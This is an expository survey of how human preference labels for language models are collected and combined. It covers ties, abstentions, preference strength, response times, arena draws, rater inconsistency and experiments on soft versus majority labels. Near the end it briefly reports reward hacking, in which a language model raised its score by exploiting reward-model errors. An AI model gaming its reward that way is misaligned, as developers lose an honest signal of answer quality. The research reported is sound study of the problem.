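Distortion is a limited guide to practice because it describes populations constructed to be difficult and depends on where the utility scale starts. Suppose the abstainers in the example have no preference, and all hundred raters get a benefit of 10 from either response on top of the benefits in the table. Choosing B instead of A still loses 42 units, but the ratio falls from 3.3 to 1.04.

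### What anonymous labels leave out

Shirali and colleagues ask what a builder would have to record to do better. They assume that users fall into types, each with its own utilities, and that the dataset does not show which type of user gave each label. They prove that, under these assumptions, no method can reliably learn which response has the higher average utility, even with only two responses and two types. They also prove that no method that minimises a sum of losses, as most training does, can learn how much the types differ.

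Linking two labels from the same rater is enough to learn about how raters differ. Suppose B gets 50% of the votes, either because everyone is indifferent and guesses or because half the raters are certain of A and half are certain of B. If raters judged the same pair twice, with fresh randomness each time, they would pick B both times in 25% of cases in the first population and 50% in the second. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict such joint answers from pairs of different questions, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. They use the model to estimate how much utilities vary, and then correct the loss used in direct preference optimisation.

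The correction is approximate. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary training favoured a compromise response, while the responses with the highest average utility lay on either side of it. The correction moved the policy towards those responses, and a stronger correction than the theory recommends moved it further.

If every type labels every pair, the average utility difference can be calculated exactly, using only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose one type gains 5 from A and the other gains 1 from B. Both pick A 26.7% of the time, and both pick B 0.49% of the time. The odds of A among unanimous pairs are therefore 54.6 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 54.6 is 4. Dividing by the number of types gives 2, which is A's average lead. The method works because multiplying the types' odds adds their utility differences.

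In this case the builder would discard 73% of the labelled pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and yields the right answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

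The researchers tested the unanimous-label method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on real prompts and responses, with labels from three simulated types of rater who liked long, short or medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average utility on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For direct preference optimisation, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers kept drawing answers for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

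### Asking raters how much they care

Many interfaces already measure strength of preference by asking raters to choose between levels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". To measure benefit from these answers, the builder has to give each level a weight. In the example, if A's supporters all say "significantly" and B's all say "slightly", A wins whenever the stronger answer counts for more than 1.5 times the weaker one. The true ratio is 5, so the builder could be badly wrong about the weights and still pick the response with the greater benefit. Small differences in total benefit are much harder to detect this way, because people use such scales differently.

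*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies ballots on which voters can mark a preference as strong. In one example, two people choosing dinner both rank pizza first, then steak, then a burger. An ordinary ranking treats them alike, even though one mildly prefers pizza and the other is a vegetarian who can eat nothing else on the list.

In one voting model, voters and options are points in space, and voters prefer closer options. If voters may choose whether to mark strong preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than with ordinary rankings, because an unmarked preference could still be strong. The guarantee can improve only if everyone must use the mark in the same way. For preference data, this suggests giving raters a required strength question that concretely defines each level, instead of an optional box.

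A strength scale also gives B's supporters a reason to exaggerate. Drexl and Kleiner give this concern a theoretical basis. They find that majority voting maximises total welfare within a class of plausible rules for collective decisions.

Economists have proposed several ways to discourage exaggeration. Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2018), in *When Costly Voting is Beneficial*, list schemes in which voters save votes for later decisions, get extra votes to use on the issues they care about most, or trade votes. A builder could adapt the idea by giving each rater ten "strong" marks for every hundred pairs, so that using a mark on one pair would leave fewer for the rest. This would show which pairs matter most to each rater, but it would give all raters the same total influence, so it avoids the problem of comparing strength of preference between people rather than solving it.

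Exaggeration is probably a smaller danger with paid raters than with voters, since most raters gain nothing from changing the model. Careless use of the scale is more likely than exaggeration. However, an activist group that volunteers to label political questions would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Timing the answer

People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them. Echenique and colleagues use decision times to estimate average preference from anonymous raters who each answer once. They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decision-making in psychology. In this model, evidence accumulates as a random walk with a steady drift v, the difference in utility between the two options. The person decides when the total reaches b or −b, so b measures caution.

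Without the response times, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with a probability of σ(2bv) of picking the first option. The response times help show how strong a preference is. If b is 1.25, as in the paper's simulations, the model gives an average decision time of 1.56 units for an indifferent person, 1.06 for someone with a drift of 1 and 0.25 for someone with a drift of 5. The last two people would be hard to distinguish by their choices alone, since both nearly always pick the better option.

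The estimator works in two steps:

1. Estimate b from the distribution of response times, mainly from the fastest answers.
2. Record each choice as 1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time and b, and take the average.

Quick answers get large weights, and very slow ones get weights close to zero. Echenique and colleagues prove that the average converges to the population's true average utility difference. Under the model's assumptions, a builder with enough data could therefore reduce the distortion to 1.

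They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, where 1 means the same direction. The standard method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because the standard method was already close to the target.

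Applying this to language models would be harder. Choosing between two sums of money takes little reading, whereas a rater may spend several minutes reading two long answers and a few seconds deciding. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for time not spent deciding, but here that time would vary with each pair and rater. They also note that standard preference datasets do not yet record response times.

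A more serious problem is that the method assumes all raters are equally cautious. A hasty rater would appear to care deeply, and a careful one would appear nearly indifferent. Raters who are paid by the task have a reason to hurry, and those who click without reading would get some of the largest weights. Their votes would mostly cancel out if they clicked at random, but if they tended to click on the longer answer, the method would amplify that habit.

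### Choosing whom to ask

A builder with a limited budget can also choose whose preferences to measure. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) consider a dataset in which a language model predicts most people's preferences and the builder buys true labels for the rest. Their method repeatedly picks the label expected to improve welfare most. The expected gain is larger when the prediction is probably wrong, when the person's preferences are poorly represented so far, and when the builder has given that person a higher weight.

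"Welfare" here means how accurately the training labels represent a person's preferences, not how much the person benefits from a response. The method therefore does not measure whether A's supporters care more than B's. The builder could use it to direct more questions to people with a lot at stake, but would have to identify them beforehand.

In tests with simulated users, true labels for 20% of the comparisons produced 75% to 86% of the average improvement from a full set. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of a chosen tenth of the users, that group received over a third of the questions, and everyone else was represented less well. Giving more priority to poorly represented people reduced this loss. In the Pell Grant case, a builder could use such weights to hear from more low-income students, which is probably easier than measuring how much each student cares.

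### When silence means not caring

The methods above are meant to measure strength of preference directly. Economists have shown that majority voting can reflect it without anyone measuring it, if voting is voluntary and takes some effort.

Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, begin with a population in which 51% slightly prefer one candidate and 49% strongly prefer the other. If everyone votes, the slight majority wins. If voting is costly, people compare the cost with what their vote is worth to them, as in Meir and Ghalme's model. Here a vote is worth the benefit from winning multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the result. Those with more at stake are willing to bear a higher cost, so more of them vote. If costs are spread evenly from zero upwards, the expected numbers of votes satisfy

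votes for A / votes for B = (total benefit to A's supporters / total benefit to B's supporters) × (chance that a vote for A decides / chance that a vote for B decides).

The last factor favours whichever side is behind, because an extra vote is more likely to matter there. This effect can narrow the lead of the option with the greater total benefit but cannot reverse it. If A had the greater total and still trailed, both factors on the right would be above 1, which would put A ahead. In large elections, the option with the greater total benefit therefore wins, even against 90% of the population if the other 10% care more than nine times as much.

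In the published version of *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2015) allow more uncertainty about the size of the electorate. They give conditions under which the result holds with certainty in the limit, and show that it can fail without those conditions.

In the running example, suppose that only raters with more than 2 at stake answer. B's 18 supporters abstain, and A wins by 12 to 0. Suppose instead that a rater's chance of answering is 10% for each unit at stake. B then gets 1.8 votes on average and A gets 6, which is proportional to their total benefits of 18 and 60.

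Chakravarty and colleagues ask whether this is worth the effort it demands from voters. In their example, one person values A at 20 and two people value B at 6 each. If voting takes no effort, B wins and produces a total value of 12. If voting takes effort equivalent to 6, B's supporters stay home and A wins, producing 20, or 14 after subtracting the effort. But if B's supporters value B at 9 each, the effort needed to deter them is greater than the gain of 2 from choosing A. They find that requiring effort is most useful when many people have almost nothing at stake, like the 50 indifferent raters. They also describe the opposite arrangement in Australia, where voting is compulsory and people who follow the order of the ballot give the first candidate an edge of about 1%. Forcing raters to choose between two responses can introduce the same kind of bias.

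Other work on costly voting is less encouraging for this use. Börgers (2004), in *Costly Voting*, argues against compulsory voting, but everyone in the model has the same amount at stake, so abstaining doesn't indicate how strong a preference is. The benefit of voluntary voting comes from sparing people the effort of voting. Krasa and Polborn (2005) extend that model to cases where nobody knows in advance how popular each side is. They find that too few people vote in large electorates, and that paying voters can improve the result.

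### Paid raters

Krishna and Morgan's argument depends on voters caring about the result and weighing their small chance of changing it against the effort of voting. Paid raters fit this description badly. They may never use the model, and they almost certainly won't use it for the prompt they are judging. If a rater did have a personal stake worth $5, and the label had a one in a thousand chance of deciding what the model says, answering would be worth half a cent to that rater, much less than the pay for even a cheap comparison.

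Pay and effort therefore determine who answers. If raters earn the same for skipping a pair as for judging it, they have a reason to skip long or difficult pairs, even those that matter a lot to users. If they earn money only when they choose, they have a reason to pick a response even when they are indifferent. Under either scheme, a builder cannot infer from a skip that the rater had little at stake. The builder therefore cannot assume that the response chosen by most of the paid raters who answered has the greater benefit. In the example, B's 18 supporters answered although they had little at stake.

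The argument may apply better to unpaid users who rate answers to their own questions. They care about the answer, and rating it takes a little effort, so those who bother probably care more than those who don't. But one vote has almost no chance of changing the model, and some people may vote out of habit or annoyance. A company could check by asking a random sample of users who didn't vote how much the difference between the two answers mattered to them.

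A builder could imitate the effect with paid raters by asking them to report a tie unless they would mind getting the other response. If all 18 of B's supporters then reported ties, A would win by 12 to 0. But a cut-off can also hide many small benefits. If B had 70 lukewarm supporters instead of 18, B would have the greater total benefit, 70 against 60, but A would still win by 12 to 0. A scale that gives slight preferences a small weight avoids that mistake.

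## What a tie or a missing answer means

A paid rater who skips a pair may have a lot at stake or nothing at all, and a tie is almost as ambiguous. If the 50 raters who chose a tie in the example found A and B equally good, their answers are evidence that the two scores should be close, and the half-vote rule gives B a lead of 0.150. If they don't mind which response they get, the raters who do mind can decide, and dropping the ties gives B a lead of 0.405. Dropping them also makes sense if the 50 couldn't judge the responses or never read them properly, because their answers then contain no information about A and B.

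The methods differ partly because they are based on different guesses about what raters were thinking. Researchers know less about this than one might expect, mainly because dataset builders seldom ask them.

### What raters could answer

Preference datasets differ widely in how they let raters avoid choosing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer dataset, Community Alignment, for which 3,603 people in five countries picked the best of four responses. The table compares these with datasets from earlier sections. The first three rows are of historical interest, since newer models have long replaced the ones trained on that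 data.

| Dataset | Year | Answers open to raters | Treatment of answers without a clear choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | A, B, "tie" or "can't tell" | Ties count as 0.5; "can't tell" pairs stay out |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | A ranking that may include ties, or a skip | Tied pairs stay out |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | A or B, with "negligibly better / unsure" as the weakest grade | Every answer counts as a win |
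| MultiPref | 2024 | A, B or a tie, from each of four raters | Users of the dataset decide |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | Six grades from −3 to 3, without a 0 | Pairs whose average rounds to 0 stay out |
| Community Alignment | 2026 | The best of four responses | Three of the six possible pairs get no judgement |
| Public arenas | ongoing | A, B, a tie or "both are bad" | Draws, 30–40% of votes, usually count as one win and one loss |

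The oldest of these datasets distinguished ties from "can't tell" more clearly than most later ones. Christiano and colleagues told raters to expect many ties when a simulated pendulum had fallen over, and many "can't tells" when it was off the side of the screen. Many of the ties were thus between two failures, which an arena voter might call "both are bad". Raters of Atari clips had to play each game for five minutes before they started, and the researchers asked them to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. This instruction produces more labels, but it may also lead some raters who can't tell to choose a tie or guess.

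Other builders merge the two answers. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which simulates human judgements of similar clips, uses 0.5 to mean that the person cannot judge. If a builder treated the 20 abstainers in the example this way, B would have 53 of 100 votes instead of 43 of 80. Its lead would shrink from 0.150 to 0.120, so the responses would look more alike even though the abstainers had no opinion.

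OpenAI encouraged ties when labellers ranked responses for InstructGPT, then dropped the tied pairs. This loses less information when labellers rank several responses than when they compare only two. Suppose a labeller ranks D first, A and B tied, and C last. Without the tied pair, A and B still have identical results against C and D, so a reward model fitted to the other five pairs should give them the same score. If A and B were the only responses, dropping the tie would leave no comparison to learn from. The labellers also rated each response from 1 to 7 before ranking, so the raw data can show whether tied responses were both good or both bad.

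Meta did nearly the opposite with Llama 2. A rater who was unsure still had to name a winner, and the reward model learned from that answer as a win. Meta's only concession was a margin m in the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

In the version with larger margins, m was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". When the two scores are equal, the slope of this loss has size σ(m), which is 0.95 for the first grade and 0.5 for the second, so the second pushed the scores apart about half as hard. The margin made little difference to accuracy, which rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on the clearest pairs and fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on the "unsure" ones. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale, and that most developers now reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected".

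Meta collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches, using its latest models to write the responses. *Llama 2* reports that the share of "negligibly better / unsure" answers rose dramatically as the models improved. Two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The rule for handling ties could therefore matter much more in the last batch than in the first.

In Community Alignment, the missing labels come from the design. Picking the best of four responses settles the three pairs that include the winner and leaves the other three without a judgement. The unjudged pairs always consist of two responses that the rater liked less than the winner, so the gaps are not random.

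### Ties that come from the responses

A rater can have strong views on a subject and still have no preference between two responses. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four responses to an everyday question included at least one that reflected traditional values, and how often it included at least one that reflected a concern with economic and physical security. When they sampled the four responses independently, which is the usual method, the averages across models were 15% and 30%, respectively. When they asked for four responses with diverse values in a single request, the averages rose to 60% and 53%.

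In one of their examples, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious rater who would value an answer that draws on faith might see two secular answers and report a tie. The tie is accurate for that pair, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the rater doesn't care how a chatbot talks about grief.

Raters can also report a tie when large differences between two responses cancel out. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the responses in two safety datasets under each of 21 principles, such as avoiding harm. The principles conflicted on roughly 15% to 20% of pairs. In one of their illustrations, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply and "See a doctor" is better at referring the user to an expert. A rater who weighs these equally would report a tie, as would a rater comparing two near-copies. The first tie is more useful for training because it shows how people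 balance caution against helpfulness, while the reward model would probably have given the near-copies similar scores anyway.

### Draws in public arenas

Arenas provide the largest body of data on ties. Tang and colleagues found that rating systems made better predictions when they ignored draws, though the gain was small in absolute terms. With Elo, for example, accuracy on Search Arena, where the models can search the web, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random had almost no effect, so the gain didn't come merely from using fewer votes.

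To find out when voters declare draws, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones (a subjectivity of 0). The most subjective questions produced somewhat fewer draws, and intermediate ratings made no significant difference. These effects are moderate. If 35% of votes on other questions are draws, a ratio of 1.37 implies 48% on the easiest questions, where more than half of voters would still name a winner.

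The pattern fits the idea that tied answers are equally good, but it fits just as well with voters caring little which one wins. A greeting, for example, is a very easy prompt, and few people care which of two greetings a chatbot uses. Tang and colleagues did not ask voters why they chose a draw. The difficulty ratings also came from a language model, so a question rated trivial may have been hard for the person who asked it. The result is good evidence that draws depend on the question, but not that the voters were careless or that the two answers in a drawn vote differed in quality.

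*Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers themselves, using 5,103 single-question votes from Search Arena, of which 20.5% were ties and another 11.4% were "both bad". For each question, GPT-4.1 listed about a dozen relevant facts and scored each answer by how many it contained. Where voters had declared a tie, the difference between the two scores was most often close to zero. This is more direct support for reading ties as equal quality.

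But it leaves many ties unexplained. The researchers counted two answers as level if their scores differed by no more than 0.07, a cut-off they chose because it split the human ties about equally between "A ahead", "B ahead" and "level". So in roughly two thirds of the ties, one answer was ahead on facts by more than the cut-off. Those voters may have found the extra facts unimportant, cared more about clarity, or not noticed the difference.

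### Differences that raters miss

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because they are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle error may be much worse than its rival, but raters who miss the error will split about evenly. In Xing's model,

log-odds of choosing B = default tendency + attention × true gap.

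The default tendency covers habits such as picking the first response or the longer one. If it is zero, the choosers' log-odds of 0.405 could come from a true gap of 0.405 and full attention (a multiplier of 1), or from a gap of 4.05 and a tenth of the attention. Xing proves that votes alone cannot distinguish these cases. More votes improve the estimate of the gap multiplied by the attention, but not of either one separately. The number of votes needed to tell which response is better also grows with the inverse square of the attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes.

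Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example with three responses, A is the best and C the worst, but the multiplier is ten times as large for B against C as for A against C. B therefore beats C by a much wider margin than A does, and the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank B first.

A tie button would not solve this problem, because a rater who overlooks the error will sincerely report a tie. A builder could instead give a random sample of tied pairs to raters with more time, more expertise or better tools. If these raters also report a tie, it is probably genuine, and the share of pairs where they prefer one answer suggests how much the original raters missed.

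Christiano and colleagues made a cruder allowance for inattention. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted share for B is 0.9 × σ(gap) + 0.05 and cannot exceed 95%. To match the choosers' 60%, the gap has to rise from 0.405 to 0.452, a modest correction. The model uses the same error rate for obvious and confusing pairs, and Xing's argument gives reason to doubt that assumption.

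### Answers with no stable preference behind them

Some raters may have no settled judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is common, and that developers should check whether answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially unrelated answers. Respondents often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results shift dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and when raters must choose between A and B, non-attitudes look the same as real preferences.

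Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that one person gave to two very similar items on a scale from 0 to 100, and called them inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Scores were inconsistent in 19.9% of 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and in 35.7% of 673 cases in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

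The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some of the differences were justified. Even in the three pairs whose prompts meant the same thing, though, 29% of cases differed by more than 15 points.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given very different scores to an identical exchange. Based on their own reading of the content, they judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be preferences that the rater had made up on the spot, depending on what seemed relevant at the time. These proportions describe the discrepancies they examined, not ratings in general.

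Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. Inconsistent raters were also more lenient, with scores 13.2 points lower on average, so their errors did not simply cancel out. This deserves attention from anyone who collects safety labels, but I would not take it as proof that the filtered verdicts are better. — 

A rater who scores every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Some close majorities would also flip if a builder removed the same number of raters at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

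Their evidence comes from scores, and choosing between two responses is often easier than scoring one. A builder can run a similar check on choices by showing raters some pairs twice. If raters pick at random both times on a share f of these pairs and repeat their choice on the rest, the two answers match on 1 − f/2 of the pairs. A match rate of 90% would mean that a fifth of the answers were guesses. Repeating pairs also helps interpret ties. A rater who reports a tie both times is probably indifferent, whereas one who answers A, then a tie, then B over three showings probably has no settled view.

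### AI judges that rarely declare a tie

Language models pick a winner more often than arena voters do. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to judge the Search Arena answers directly, and it declared a tie on only 4.25% of the questions. Human voters chose either "tie" or "both bad" on 31.9%.

On the 3,475 questions where the voter picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed 2,298 times and chose the other answer 1,102 times. That leaves about 75 ties, so roughly 140 of its ties fell on the 1,600 or so questions where the voter called a draw. It therefore named a winner on about nine in ten of those draws.

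The instructions explain some of this, because they called for a tie if both answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, a much narrower test than a voter would apply. GPT-4.1 is also several generations old, and newer judges may behave differently. But the two language models that Liu, Ge and Zhu used to look for ties found them in only about 0.5% and 2% of pairs, so low tie rates aren't unique to one model or one set of instructions.

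A low tie rate in AI-labelled data is therefore poor evidence that the responses differ. The missing ties may also bias the data more than they would with human raters. People who have to choose between equal responses break the tie in different ways, so their biases partly cancel out. A single judge model with a slight bias toward longer answers can apply it to every close pair. Builders could run each pair in both orders and record a tie when the preferred response changes, but this detects only a bias toward one position, not toward length.

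### When abstainers differ from choosers

Leaving out the abstainers is harmless if they would have split like the choosers, but they may not have. Suppose 15 of the 20 abstainers in the example privately prefer A and 5 prefer B. If all of them had answered, A would have led 27 to 23 instead of trailing 12 to 18. With ties dropped and β = 0.1, a policy that favours B by 58 to 1 would instead favour A by about 5 to 1.

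As in Meir and Ghalme's model of voting, a larger panel would not help. If the builder assumes nothing about the 20 abstainers, B's share of the raters with a preference could be anywhere from 36%, if all 20 prefer A, to 76%, if all 20 prefer B. A wins if at least 14 of the abstainers prefer it.

Survey statisticians usually deal with missing answers by reweighting. They estimate each person's chance of answering from known characteristics, then weight each answer by one divided by that chance, so that people who answer also stand in for similar people who don't. If the responses being compared contain computer code, for example, one such characteristic could be whether a rater can read code.

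| Raters | Prefer A | Prefer B | Indifferent | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 who read code | 3 | 15 | 50 | All 68 |
| 32 who don't | 24 | 8 | 0 | 9 who prefer A and 3 who prefer B |

The builder sees only 12 answers for A, 18 for B, and 50 ties. Everyone in the first group answered, so their votes keep a weight of 1. In the second group, 12 of 32 answered (37.5%), so each of their votes gets a weight of 32/12, or 2.67. A's total is then 3 + 9 × 2.67 = 27, and B's is 15 + 3 × 2.67 = 23, the same totals that a full set of answers would have produced.

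This works because, within each group, the chance of answering doesn't depend on which response the rater prefers. The method needs that assumption, but the answers cannot confirm it. If the 20 abstainers had split 10 to 10, the builder would have seen the same data and calculated the same 27 to 23, but the true count would have been 28 to 22 for B. Reweighting by the wrong characteristic, such as age when the real cause is the ability to read code, can leave most of the error uncorrected.

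Every group must also have some chance of answering. If none of the 32 had answered, there would have been no votes from them to weight. Large weights reduce precision even when the assumption holds, because a few people then count for many. In the example, the 30 weighted votes are about as precise as 24 unweighted ones.

Going back to some of the abstainers is more reliable. The builder could draw 10 of the 20 at random, offer them more time or a plain explanation of the code, and count each new answer twice. Over many pairs, this replaces a guess about the abstainers with a measurement, as long as most of those selected can now answer. Some still won't be able to tell which response is better, and the builder should let them say so, since pressing them to choose would probably produce an answer with no real preference behind it.

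## What happens when models are trained on each kind of label

Several teams have trained the same model on different labels made from the same judgements. This is the most direct way to compare the labels, but which label does best often depends on how the researchers score the trained model. The experiments also provide less evidence about indifferent raters than about raters who disagree.

### Split votes and confident models

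In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first asked why raters disagree. They obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5. They took the difference between a rater's two HelpSteer2 scores as that rater's preference. Raters disagreed about the winner on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs where no rater had more than a slight preference.

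The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. The table lists the most common causes, and one disagreement can have more than one.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
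| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Taste, for instance in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |

Errors play a part in at most a quarter of the cases, so most split votes seem to reflect what people want rather than carelessness. That weakens the case for using a majority vote to remove noise. However, the researchers assigned the causes using their own judgment, and they agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

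They then trained Llama 3 8B as a reward model in two ways, first on one majority label per pair and then on every individual label. On held-out pairs, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 50%. These are the averages for MultiPref:

| Held-out pairs | Number | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
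| Agreed preference (nobody chose the other response) | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% |
| Agreed tie (most raters reported a tie) | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| Split vote | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% |
| Split vote with significant preferences on both sides | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident about split pairs as about agreed ones. Training on all the labels lowered confidence on both, but it still hardly differed between them. A model that had learnt how raters divide would predict close to 50% on an even split. The result was slightly better on HelpSteer2, where the model trained on all labels had a confidence of 67.8% on split pairs and 71.8% on agreed ones.

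The lower confidence also matters less than it might appear. At β = 0.1, a prediction of 79.8% multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 900,000, and a prediction of 66.3% multiplies them by nearly 900. In both cases, the policy would almost always choose the favoured response.

Under both kinds of training, reward models were least confident on pairs that raters agreed were ties. This may be because responses that most people find equal tend to resemble each other, so a reward model gives them similar scores. Pairs that split raters often contrast a long answer with a short one, and a model that gives each answer a single score has to favour one of them.

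Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap in scores indicates a split vote. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen split pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair without a split, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels reached 0.458 and the one trained on all labels 0.438, both slightly worse than guessing. Their own model, which reached 0.615, predicts an average score and a spread for each response, and assigns separate bands of score differences to ties, slight preferences and significant preferences. Because it differs from the other two models in several ways, the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the kind of label.

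### Several reward models instead of one

Later work attributes the problem to having only one score per response. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small group of reward models and try to make the share of models that score a response higher match the share of raters who prefer it. Five models could match the 30 choosers in the example, with three scoring B higher and two scoring A higher. The developer could then train one policy on each model and pick a policy at random for each request. If each policy followed its reward model, A would appear in about 40% of answers, whereas a single policy trained on a soft label of 0.6 at β = 0.1 gives A less than 2% of the time.

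They build the group one model at a time. The first model learns from the vote shares, each later one learns from the remaining error, and they readjust the models' weights after each addition. They prove that the number of models needed depends on the error the developer will accept, not on the number of raters. Halving the acceptable average squared error roughly doubles the number of models in their guarantee.

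On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four models based on Llama 3 8B were enough to match held-out vote shares better than any single model that only picks a winner for each pair. This benchmark is easy to beat, because picking a winner on a 60–40 pair gives a squared error of at least 0.4², or 0.16, while one Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% and have no error. The group's real advantage over a soft label should appear once developers train policies. In an approximation of that step, each model ranked 100 sampled responses to each of 50 prompts, and the models' rankings differed.

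### Soft labels against majority labels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares the labels more directly, by training ordinary Bradley–Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels for the same pairs. Three of the four datasets have human raters: MultiPref (8,000 pairs after processing), HelpSteer2 (9,000) and HelpSteer3 (20,000). In the fourth, PersonalLLM (40,000), ten reward models serve as the raters. The paper tests the trained models on RewardBench and PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

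The next table shows results for the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Each cell gives the soft-label result first. The loss is the logistic loss on the test labels, and a model that always predicts 50% would get 0.69.

| Training data, model size | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench loss | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% / 58.6% | 0.73 / 1.13 | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.70 / 0.89 |
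| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% / 73.5% | 0.60 / 0.58 | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% / 64.8% | 0.81 / 0.89 | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.88 / 1.00 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% / 68.6% | 0.72 / 1.28 | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.76 / 1.23 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% / 69.0% | 0.58 / 0.90 | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.66 / 0.91 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% / 85.1% | 0.42 / 0.44 | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.73 / 0.67 |

Neither kind of label consistently produces more accurate models. Soft labels do better in four of the six comparisons on RewardBench, and most of the differences on PPE-P are too small to be very meaningful. For the 3B models trained on MultiPref, majority labels are ahead on RewardBench (75.9% to 71.7%), but soft labels are ahead on PPE-P (59.3% to 57.1%). Soft labels also give a lower loss in 9 of the 12 comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin.

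A lower loss doesn't always mean that a model has learnt more. On RewardBench, the 1B model trained on soft labels from MultiPref was right on only 44.7% of pairs, which is below chance, while the one trained on majority labels was right on 58.6%. The soft-label model still had a far lower loss, because it had little confidence in its wrong answers. Always predicting 50% would have given a lower loss than either model.

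The researchers also used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to improve a small language model, and evaluated its answers with UltraRM-13b, a stronger reward model. When they generated up to 64 answers per prompt and kept the one the 3B model scored highest, soft and majority labels performed about equally well. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the reward model trained on majority labels soon led to worse answers. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which the language model raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model.

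The spread of the scores may explain part of the difference. Picking the best of several answers depends only on the order of their scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, and majority labels produced wider gaps. With the same penalty for moving away from the starting model, wider gaps push the policy further from it. A fair test would tune the penalty separately for each kind of label.

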